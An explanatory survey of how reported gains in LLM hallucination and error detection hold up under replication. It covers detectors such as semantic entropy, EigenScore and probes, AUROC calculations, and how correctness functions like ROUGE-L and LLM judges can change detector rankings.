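# Replicability of Reported Gains in LLM Error and Hallucination Detection

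## What it means to say that one detector beats another

Hallucination detection is the task of estimating how likely an answer from a large language model is to be wrong. A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes over its whole vocabulary. Those probabilities come from training on very large amounts of text, but a likely continuation may be false. Models produce invented court precedents and wrong dates as fluently as correct answers. Since about 2022, researchers have proposed many automatic methods for flagging wrong answers, and most of their papers contain a table in which the new method outscores the older ones.

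### Hallucinations, errors and detectors

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) quotes a common definition, content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and notes that the word is now used for many other failures. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, distinguishes source faithfulness, which is whether the document the model received supports a statement, from factuality, which is whether the statement is true. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but unfaithful, while one that repeats the article's mistake is faithful but false. Benchmarks also differ in whether they label a whole response, a stretch of text inside it or a single claim. Belikova and Rykov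 conclude that headline scores from such different benchmarks are not directly comparable, even when the papers use the same word for what they measure.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect a narrower class of errors, which they call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change when the model is asked again with a different random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (wrong) on the next. A misconception that the model learned in training and repeats every time is not a confabulation and has a different cause. Their experiments nevertheless count every wrong answer as a target, because comparing an answer with a reference shows whether it is wrong but not why.

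Here, a hallucination is an answer, or part of one, that is false or unsupported by the source given to the model. A detector is any procedure that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong, and the tested model is the language model whose answers it scores. Most of the experiments concern whole answers to short factual questions, where "hallucination" and "error" mean nearly the same thing.

### From a question to a table of scores

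Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a typical claim in *INSIDE*, which proposed a detector named EigenScore. They tested it on LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, openly available models that are small and old by current standards. They asked each model questions from four standard sets: CoQA (7,983 questions from conversations about a passage), SQuAD (5,928 questions about Wikipedia passages), Natural Questions (3,610 queries that people typed into Google) and TriviaQA (9,960 trivia questions). For each question they collected the model's answer and ten more sampled at random.

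Next they needed to know which answers were wrong. To avoid marking thousands of answers by hand, researchers use a correctness function, a rule that compares each answer with a reference answer. Chen and colleagues used two. One counts an answer as right if its word overlap with the reference exceeds a threshold, and the other does the same with a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The results can be debatable. In one of their examples, the question is where the body best absorbs iron and the reference is "in the duodenum". The model's answer, "in the small intestine", counts as wrong although the duodenum is part of the small intestine. Such mistakes add noise, and they can also favour one detector over another if they correlate with its scores.

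Each detector then scores the same answers, and the researchers summarise how well its scores separate wrong from right. The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, and it is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers the scores 0.5 and 0.2. There are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answers at 0.9 and 0.6 outscore both right answers, which makes four pairs in the right order. The wrong answer at 0.4 outscores the right answer at 0.2 but falls below the one at 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. For $W$ wrong answers with scores $s_i$ and $R$ right answers with scores $t_j$, the formula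 is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{W R}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\mathbb{1}[s_i > t_j],$$

with half a point for a tie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Many papers multiply by 100 and call each hundredth a point.

AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's scores. Dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, which is why it can compare a detector that outputs an entropy with one that outputs a probability. For the same reason, a high AUROC does not mean that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% risk of error, and it does not provide a threshold for rejecting answers.

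These are the AUROC scores, times 100, that Chen and colleagues reported for LLaMA-7B, with similarity in meaning as the correctness function:

| Detector | CoQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64.1 | 57.5 | 74.0 | 83.6 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 68.7 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 83.4 |
| Lexical similarity | 74.8 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 82.6 |
| EigenScore | 80.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 82.7 |

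Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it. Length-normalised entropy averages that quantity over the sampled answers, and lexical similarity measures how many words the sampled answers share. Chen and colleagues describe their results as state of the art on several benchmarks, which the table partly supports. On CoQA, EigenScore beats perplexity by 16.3 points but the best older detector by only 5.6. On Natural Questions, its lead over the best older detector is 2.5 points, and on TriviaQA, perplexity beats EigenScore by 0.9. Chen and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to the answers being mostly one or two words long, so that averaging token probabilities loses little information.

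The EigenScore paper's appendix adds a comparison with stronger detectors on CoQA. For two of them, including semantic entropy, the paper copies scores from another team's paper instead of running the methods. It also adopts that team's number of samples, which for LLaMA meant five answers per question instead of ten. EigenScore leads semantic entropy there by 71.2 to 64.9 on LLaMA-7B, but it scored 80.4 on the same model and questions in the main table. The 6.3-point gap between the two detectors is smaller than the 9.2-point gap between EigenScore's two runs under different settings.

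### The detectors that recur

Detectors differ in what they need from the tested model, which determines who can use them. Some need only the text of the answers, which any customer of a commercial model can get. Some need the token probabilities, which not every provider discloses. Others need the model's internal states, also called activations or hidden states. These are lists of numbers that the model computes in each layer on the way to the next token, and only someone who runs the model can read them. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors through one pipeline, groups them by the access they need. Detectors also differ in whether they need labelled training data, meaning example answers already marked right or wrong.

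Perplexity is the simplest detector in common use. It averages the negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the $T$ tokens of its answer:

$$-\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_T}{T},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token number $t$, given the question and the tokens before it. (Strictly this is the logarithm of perplexity, which ranks answers identically.) An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.40. The method needs token probabilities and no training.

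Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They showed the model a question and its own proposed answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and used the probability of the first option as a measure of confidence. On short answers, this worked better when the prompt also listed several other answers sampled from the model. P(True) requires token probabilities. It does not require labels, though Farquhar and colleagues put up to twenty labelled examples in the prompt when they used it as a baseline.

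SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), works from text alone and without labels. It draws fresh answers to the same prompt (twenty in the original experiments) and gives a sentence a high risk score when those answers do not support it. It has five variants, which check for support in different ways, from counting rare words to prompting a second language model. The choice of variant matters when comparing detectors. Chen and colleagues used the variant based on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. In the original paper, that variant was the weakest of the five at finding false sentences.

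Semantic entropy also samples several answers, then groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, and a language model makes that judgement. If $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $C_i$, the score is

$$-\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i).$$

In the simplest version, called discrete, $P(C_i)$ is the share of sampled answers in the group. Ten answers score 0 if they all have the same meaning, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if they all have different meanings. The discrete version needs only the text of the answers, the standard version also needs token probabilities, and neither needs labels.

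EigenScore applies the same idea to internal states. It represents each of the ten sampled answers by the activations at its last token in a middle layer, computes the matrix of covariances between these ten vectors, and averages the logarithms of its eigenvalues. The score is low when the answers lie close together. The method also trims extreme activations, and it needs no labels.

Methods that measure disagreement between samples all miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues give an example. When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered the Detroit Red Wings in every sample, but the reference answer is the Montreal Canadiens. EigenScore, lexical similarity and SelfCheckGPT all classified the wrong answer as correct, and so did perplexity.

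Another kind of detector, the probe, is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduce SAPLMA, a network with three small hidden layers that outputs the probability that a statement is true. They trained it on labelled true and false statements and tested it on a topic left out of training. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, by Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), are simpler, each a logistic regression on the activations of one answer. They are trained to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low, so training requires sampled answers but no correctness labels.

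Contrast-consistent search (CCS) gives the model two opposed versions of each statement and looks for a direction in the activations that classifies them oppositely. It uses no labels, though Azaria and Mitchell objected that it needs training data from the same topic as the test. HaloScope takes unlabelled answers, estimates from the geometry of their activations which are probably hallucinations, and trains a classifier on those estimates. MIND trains without human labels on the model's hidden states during generation, so that it can flag hallucinations in real time. ReDeEP is designed for answers based on retrieved documents. It uses internal signals to estimate how much an answer draws on the documents and how much on knowledge stored in the model, with some labelled examples for tuning. *SEReDeEP* (2025) adds semantic entropy probes to this method.

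| Detector | Access needed | Labelled training data |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | No |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | Optional examples in the prompt |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | No |
| Semantic entropy | Text or token probabilities | No |
| EigenScore | Internal states | No |
| SAPLMA | Internal states | Yes |
| Semantic entropy probes | Internal states | No |
| CCS, HaloScope, MIND | Internal states | No |
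| ReDeEP | Internal states | Some, for tuning |

### Two headline results

Farquhar and colleagues made the field's best-known claim, for semantic entropy, in *Nature* in June 2024. They drew 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, Wikipedia, the life sciences, Google queries and school arithmetic, and withheld any accompanying passages so that the models would make more mistakes. Six models answered in single sentences: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct. The researchers computed the entropy from ten sampled answers per question. The answer being judged was a further sample, drawn at a low temperature to keep it close to the model's most probable reply, and GPT-4 marked it against the reference answer.

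Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for ordinary entropy without grouping by meaning, and 0.687 for a simple probe trained on correct and incorrect answers. The average for semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. They gave the overall averages without standard errors because, they argued, the spread reflects the chosen models and questions more than the method. That is reasonable for an average over such different tasks, but readers have to check the separate scores in the supplement to see how often the ranking changes.

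In a second test, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. The discrete version again had the highest AUROC. But if a user rejected the riskiest fifth of the claims or more, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate when P(True) ranked the risk.

The claim for semantic entropy probes depends more on which questions are used for testing. Kossen and colleagues compared them with accuracy probes, which have the same form but train on correctness labels. On question sets absent from the training data, the semantic entropy probes scored 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On question sets used in training, the two kinds performed about equally, with average differences from −2.0 to 2.8 points. Full semantic entropy did better than either kind of probe, but it takes more computation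 because it needs ten answers beyond the one the probes read.

The older papers report their main results in measures other than AUROC, so their figures cannot be compared with an AUROC of 0.790. Manakul and colleagues reported 93.42 for their best variant of SelfCheckGPT and 87.51 for the best score based on GPT-3's own probabilities. These are areas under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores the share of false sentences, which was 72.96% in their data. Azaria and Mitchell reported accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the tested model, on a set of statements of which half were true.

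### Four questions inside one claim

People who ask whether such a result "replicates" may mean any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same detector.

The narrowest question about a reported gain is whether the original code, rerun on the original data, gives the same number. A match is useful but shows little about the method. OATML, the Oxford group behind semantic entropy, described an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post with the same title as the group's *Nature* paper. According to the post, the code for an earlier conference paper had subtle bugs in how it handled tokens. These made the results much worse than they should have been, so rerunning the code would have reproduced the wrong figures.

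Getting the same number from a new implementation is a harder test, because the published description has to include every detail that affects the result. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) restates the design of SAPLMA in one paragraph, including the size of each layer and the number of passes through the training data, so an independent team has most of what it needs. But the result also depends on which layer the probe reads. On OPT-6.7B, average accuracy ranged from 64% with the last layer to 71% with the twentieth. Other descriptions are more ambiguous. Kossen and colleagues write in one place that they trained on every question set except the one they tested, and in another that they trained on one and tested on the rest. Small changes to a formula can matter too. Between its two papers, the OATML group changed how it estimates semantic entropy from a few samples, weighting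 each term by its probability instead of counting all terms equally. The group reports that the two estimators have the same expected value but that the new one gave much better results.

The advantage also may not hold on new models and new data. Farquhar and colleagues noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive in very capable models. All the models they tested are now several generations old. In OpenHalDet, which uses newer models and different settings, a reimplementation of semantic entropy averages only 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering.

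A lead of nine points is a difference between two scores, so it can come from a poor baseline as well as from a good new detector. Reproducing the lead exactly, or even finding it again on new data, doesn't show whether it would remain if someone had tuned the baseline as carefully as the new method.

Different fields use "reproduction" and "replication" in different and sometimes opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in 2020 to match the usage of other sciences. Here, a reproduction is a rerun of the original code on the original data, and a replication is a test of the same claim with a new implementation, new data or new models. An evaluation has a shared protocol if all detectors score the same answers, with the same labels and the same split between training and test data. Under a shared protocol, a difference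 in score cannot come from easier questions or more lenient grading, but it can still come from unequal tuning.

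## How answers are marked right or wrong

Even when a shared protocol gives every detector the same labels, mistakes in those labels can favour some detectors over others. The size of this effect depends on the correctness function.

Researchers have marked answers in many different ways. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists how 14 earlier papers evaluated their methods. (Many researchers call detectors "uncertainty estimation methods" because most of them score how unsure the tested model is.) Five papers used ROUGE, a family of word-overlap measures designed for scoring summaries. Five used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to mark an answer right or wrong, and two used human markers.

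### How word overlap fails

ROUGE-L, a common version, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives the precision $P$, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall $R$. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and an answer counts as right if its score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

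This works badly when the reference is one word and the model answers in a sentence. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model answers with a twelve-word sentence ending in that year. Recall is 1, precision is 1/12 and the score is 0.15, so the answer counts as wrong. A correct answer of $n$ words that contains a one-word reference scores $2/(n+1)$. It is marked wrong at a threshold of 0.3 if it has six or more words, and at 0.5 if it has four or more.

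Wrong answers can also be marked right. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", half the words match and the score is 0.5. A correct synonym can score lower than this wrong number. For a feature shown on a topographic map, "elevation" scores zero against the reference "relief". Janiak and colleagues report that the most frequent of these errors is penalizing long correct answers.

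Other overlap measures can mark correct answers wrong. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation of ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, returns zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words. Its version of BLEU, a machine translation measure, returns zero if either has fewer than four. Most references in the question sets they examined have one or two words, so a perfect answer can score zero.

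### Random errors and errors with a shared cause

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the effect of marking errors on AUROC depends on whether the errors are related to the detector's scores.

Suppose first that they are unrelated. Among answers that are truly right, the marker's mistakes fall on high and low risk scores alike, and the same holds among answers that are truly wrong. Let $A$ be the AUROC with perfect labels, $a$ the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. AUROC compares an answer marked wrong with an answer marked right. With probability $ab$ both marks are correct, and the detector orders the pair correctly with probability $A$. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both marks are incorrect, so the pair is the wrong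 way round and the detector gets credit with probability $1-A$. In the remaining cases the two answers are both right or both wrong in truth, and their order is a coin toss. The measured AUROC is therefore

$$A' = abA + (1-a)(1-b)(1-A) + \tfrac12\big[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\big],$$

which simplifies to

$$A' - \tfrac12 = (a+b-1)\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

The factor $a+b-1$ depends only on the marker and the answers, so every detector's result moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion. As long as the factor is positive, the detectors' ranking stays the same apart from sampling error.

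Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula for a marker that flips each label at random with probability $p$:

$$A' = A(1-2p) + p.$$

At $p = 0.1$, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66, so the better detector's lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08.

This formula is exact only if half the answers are right, as assumed in the derivation in the paper's appendix. Suppose instead that 900 of 1,000 answers are right and the marker mislabels a tenth of each group. It then marks 180 answers as wrong, but 90 of them are right, so $b$ is only 0.5, while $a$ is 810/820, or 0.988. With these values, the more general formula from Santilli and colleagues turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.65, well below the 0.74 obtained when half the answers are right. Such uneven data are common. In the experiments by Ielanskyi and colleagues, LLM judges marked 94% of the SQuAD answers from an instruction-tuned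 Llama 3 8B as right. The same detector can therefore get quite different scores on two question sets, even if the rate of marking error is the same.

Marking errors related to the detector's scores are more harmful because they can change how detectors rank. In one example, ROUGE-L marks four answers to questions with one-word references, using a threshold of 0.3. One detector, the length baseline, uses only the number of words. The other, invented for this example, separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

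| Answer | Words (length baseline) | Score from a perfect detector | ROUGE-L mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 2 | 0.2 | Right |
| Right, long | 12 | 0.1 | Wrong |
| Wrong, short | 3 | 0.8 | Wrong |
| Wrong, long | 11 | 0.9 | Wrong |

With true labels, the length baseline has an AUROC of 0.5 and the perfect detector has 1.0. With the ROUGE-L marks, the length baseline rises to 1.0, because all three answers marked wrong are longer than the one marked right. The perfect detector falls to 0.67. A single marking error reverses the ranking because ROUGE-L and the baseline both respond to length.

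Santilli and colleagues show more generally that AUROC comes out too high if the marker's mistakes tend to agree with the detector's scores, as when the marker passes wrong answers scored as low-risk or fails right answers scored as high-risk. AUROC comes out too low if the mistakes tend to disagree with the scores. Normally neither the detector nor the marker uses the other's output, so the relation must come from something in the question or the answer that affects both. This could be length, or rare words, which can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference.

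Many detectors depend on answer length. The simplest uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token answer has 0.35, so the longer answer looks riskier even though its tokens are just as probable. The standard version of semantic entropy also uses such products. Perplexity averages over tokens, which removes this direct effect of length but can leave an indirect one.

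### Changing only the correctness function

Santilli and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice by holding the answers and detectors fixed and changing only the marking. They used four models of about seven billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) and four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open (the Natural Questions queries without passages) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence".

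The study evaluated eight detectors, including answer probability, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes, and added answer length as a baseline. It marked the answers using seven correctness functions. Three measure word overlap (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and the F1 score from SQuAD), and two measure similarity between numerical representations of the texts (BERTScore and SentenceBERT). The other two are AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another, and an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B.

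The ranking of the detectors changed with the correctness function. Length did well under word overlap and text similarity but came last under the LLM judge and AlignScore. Answer probability, perplexity and the probes also shifted a lot in rank. Since the answers were identical throughout, the marking must have caused these shifts. These shifts alone do not show which marking was better, so Santilli and colleagues also collected human marks.

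Qwen2.5-7B answered 450 randomly sampled questions, 150 each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Four people marked each answer as equivalent or not equivalent to the reference. The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human marks, followed by ROUGE-L recall when every word of the reference had to appear in the answer. Recall does not fall as an answer grows longer, but a model could exploit it by listing several candidate answers. The ranking of the detectors was fairly stable across these three scoring methods.

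The other functions were very sensitive to the threshold, and the best threshold varied with the question set and how wordy the model was. Some common thresholds gave almost every answer the same label. A threshold that worked in one paper can therefore fail when another team uses the same function with a different prompt or model.

### An advantage that reverses

Janiak and colleagues applied the same idea to several published detectors, including EigenScore and semantic entropy. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. Each model answered each question once at low temperature for marking, and ten more times at a higher temperature for the detectors that need samples. The zero-shot prompt only asked the model to answer as briefly as possible, and the few-shot prompt added five examples with answers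 such as "Paris" and "Seven".

They marked every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. The judge sorted answers into correct, incorrect and refused, and refusals counted as hallucinations. Besides four detectors introduced earlier, the comparison included LogDet, which measures the spread of the hidden states within one answer, and eRank, which estimates how many dimensions those states occupy. Janiak and colleagues adapted eRank for hallucination detection themselves. These are the zero-shot AUROC scores, averaged over the three question sets:

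| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, LLM judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
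| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Whether EigenScore or semantic entropy appears better depends on how answers are marked. Under ROUGE-L, EigenScore leads by 0.012 on Llama and 0.035 on Mistral, but under the LLM judge it trails by 0.074 and 0.056. The few-shot results show the same reversal with smaller margins.

The results from Janiak and colleagues weaken the original claim for EigenScore, which rested on marking answers by ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.5 and SentenceBERT similarity at 0.9. They do not refute it, because the newer study used different models, prompts and a different threshold. ROUGE-L penalises long answers, which probably helped EigenScore because its scores correlate strongly with answer length. The correlation was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. The headline result for semantic entropy in *Nature*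 is less exposed to this problem because GPT-4 marked the answers.

When answers are marked with ROUGE-L, answer length used as a detector has the highest score in the table for both models. On NQ-Open with Mistral, it scored 0.934 under ROUGE-L and 0.634 under the judge, a larger drop than for any detector in the paper's main comparison. If counting words beats every published method, the evaluation is mostly measuring how the marking method treats long answers.

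The share of answers marked right shows why Mistral was affected more than Llama. On NQ-Open without examples, ROUGE-L marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers right and the judge marked 39.0% right, so at least 31% were right according to the judge but wrong according to ROUGE-L. Adding examples of short answers narrowed the gap, with ROUGE-L at 20.9% and the judge at 35.8%. For Llama, the gap on the same questions almost disappeared with examples (28.1% against 29.2%), and the AUROC scores under the two markings also moved closer together.

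### How large the drop is

The best-known figure from *The Illusion of Progress* is a performance drop of up to 45.9%. It refers to perplexity on NQ-Open with Mistral, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The 45.9% comes from dividing the difference of 0.268 by the lower score. The usual calculation divides by the starting score and gives 31.5%. Another table in the paper uses the usual calculation and lists eRank's average drop on Llama as 16.7%, compared with 20.2% in the main table.

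An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, so neither percentage describes the loss well. Perplexity fell from 0.352 to 0.084 above chance, losing about three quarters of its apparent ability. This severe loss is the worst in the main table. Under the LLM judge, AUROC fell for 28 of the 36 combinations of detector, model and question set and rose for the other eight. With Llama, length-normalised entropy rose on all three question sets, and semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on TriviaQA. The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is therefore too strong.

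The lowest AUROC scores need particular caution because none of the 216 scores in the two full tables is below 0.5, although 12 are within 0.02 of it. Detectors that close to guessing would normally score below 0.5 in some settings. The evaluation may have flipped the direction of any detector that did, in which case the changes at the bottom of the ranking mean little. The reversal between EigenScore and semantic entropy is not affected, because both have scores well above 0.5.

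### The human check on ROUGE

Janiak and colleagues preferred the LLM judge partly because of a human study. Three volunteers independently marked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The table compares both markers with the human consensus. Precision is the share of answers flagged as hallucinations that people also marked wrong, and recall is the share of the answers people marked wrong that the marker flagged.

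| Marker | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

ROUGE-L thus caught nearly all the wrong answers but also flagged many right ones. The text beside the table instead describes ROUGE as having high precision and missing many hallucinations. The abstract matches the table.

Janiak and colleagues also selected answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, which is a sensible way to study how ROUGE fails but makes it look worse than a random sample would. Across all answers, with the judge's labels as the standard, ROUGE-L's precision without examples was 0.73 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral. With examples, it was 0.87 and 0.74.

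The exact make-up of the sample is uncertain. It included many cases where the two markers agreed, although the appendix describes it as a set of conflicting cases. If every case were a conflict, exactly one marker would flag each hallucination, and the two recall values would add up to 1. They add up to 1.91, so at least 91% of the hallucinations must have been flagged by both markers. The random sample of 450 answers from Santilli and colleagues is better evidence that LLM judges follow human marking more closely than ROUGE does.

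### Whether length is a good detector

The high scores for length under ROUGE are mostly an artefact. The two teams disagree about how well length detects wrong answers when the marking is sound. Using an LLM judge, Santilli and colleagues found that length baselines ranked last, while Janiak and colleagues found them competitive with sophisticated detectors.

Janiak and colleagues used three length baselines: the number of tokens in the answer, the average over the ten samples and the standard deviation across the samples. Their main results on length come from the few-shot setting, whereas the 45.9% drop comes from the zero-shot setting. These are the few-shot averages under the judge:

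| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore | 0.746 | 0.694 |
| Answer length | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Part of the conflict disappears when the same baseline is compared. Santilli and colleagues measured only the length of the answer itself, and on Llama that baseline is also the weakest in this table, trailing semantic entropy by 0.10. The stronger Llama results come from the standard deviation, which measures how much the samples differ and so resembles a crude version of the methods it is compared with. On Mistral, the standard deviation is the worst of the three baselines, so a user could not simply have picked the best one in advance.

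On Mistral the conflict remains, since answer length performs as well as EigenScore and beats perplexity by 0.06. Santilli and colleagues tested the same version of Mistral, so the model cannot be the reason, but the prompt could be. Santilli and colleagues asked for complete sentences, which makes answers more similar in length. Janiak and colleagues asked for the shortest possible answer, so a confident model could reply with one word while an unsure one wrote a sentence. Janiak and colleagues' data partly fit this explanation. When they added examples of very short answers, the AUROC of answer length under the judge rose from 0.643 to 0.671 on Llama and from 0.644 to 0.693 on Mistral.

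Refusals may also contribute, because Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information" is longer than most correct answers to these questions. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers the judge marked wrong. But refusals cannot be the main cause for Mistral on TriviaQA, where it refused only 11 of the 3,842 questions and answer length still reached 0.729, the best few-shot result for answer length.

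The two judges also differed. Santilli and colleagues checked that their judge's marks did not depend on answer length, using answers on which all the human markers agreed. Janiak and colleagues did not test GPT-4o-mini this way, so if it tended to mark long answers wrong, that could have raised their length scores. Neither team varied the prompt, the treatment of refusals and the judge separately, so their experiments cannot show which of these explains the difference in results. The prompt seems the most likely reason, because length became more informative when the examples changed the format of the answers.

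Other evidence suggests that length can be a real signal, with a strength that depends on the task. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Agnimo, Korba and colleagues compared 46 detectors on Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, with the token count as a baseline. For one of the four tasks they used RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents in which people had marked the unsupported passages. The average AUROC scores for the token count were:

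| Task | What counts as an error | Token count | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Any unsupported passage | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Questions about invented entities | Failing to refuse | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Short factual questions | A wrong answer | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Long factual answers | Too few supported claims | 0.49 | 0.65 |

On RAGTruth with the larger Llama model, the token count reached an AUROC of 0.75 and beat all 46 detectors. People labeled the responses, so the bias of an LLM judge cannot explain this result. A simpler explanation is that one unsupported passage makes the whole response an error, and a longer response has more places for one. The hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of responses to 85% among the longest fifth. Within each fifth, where lengths are similar, the token count did little better than guessing, with average AUROC scores between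 0.54 and 0.57.

The definition of an error can also remove the signal. Agnimo and colleagues scored long answers by combining precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia passages support, with recall, the number of supported claims measured against a quota of 32. A response with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/32. Its combined score of 0.48 is below their threshold of 0.5, so it counts as an error because it is short, although every claim is supported. A longer response has more chances to be wrong but also comes closer to the quota, and these effects may cancel out.

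The effect of length on a detector also varies by model. On RAGTruth, when responses of similar length were compared, the probability of the whole answer still detected errors in Mistral's responses but fell to around or below chance for both Llama models. A detector's average score across models can therefore hide that it tracks length on one model but provides information beyond length on another.

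To test the influence of length on ROUGE directly, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, so that the answers became longer while the facts stayed the same. The AUROC under ROUGE rose with every increase:

| Question set | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
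| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The result shows that AUROC can improve even when neither the facts nor the method changes. It does not fully isolate the cause, because repetition changes the text graded with ROUGE and can also change the detector's scores. The detector is also unnamed in the table. Its original scores on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity in the main comparison, but its SQuAD score is 0.842, while perplexity's is 0.516.

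### Choosing a favourable marker

If rankings depend on the correctness function, a researcher who tries several can report the one that favors a new method. Ielanskyi and colleagues call this "correctness-hacking" and measured how much it could improve a method's ranking. They counted how often each of 14 detectors and baselines came in the top three across combinations of model and question set. They did this first with the average over several LLM judges as a reference, and then with the correctness function and settings that ranked each method highest.

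| Method | Top three with averaged judges | Top three with the most favourable marker |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| EigenScore | 12.5% | 25.0% |

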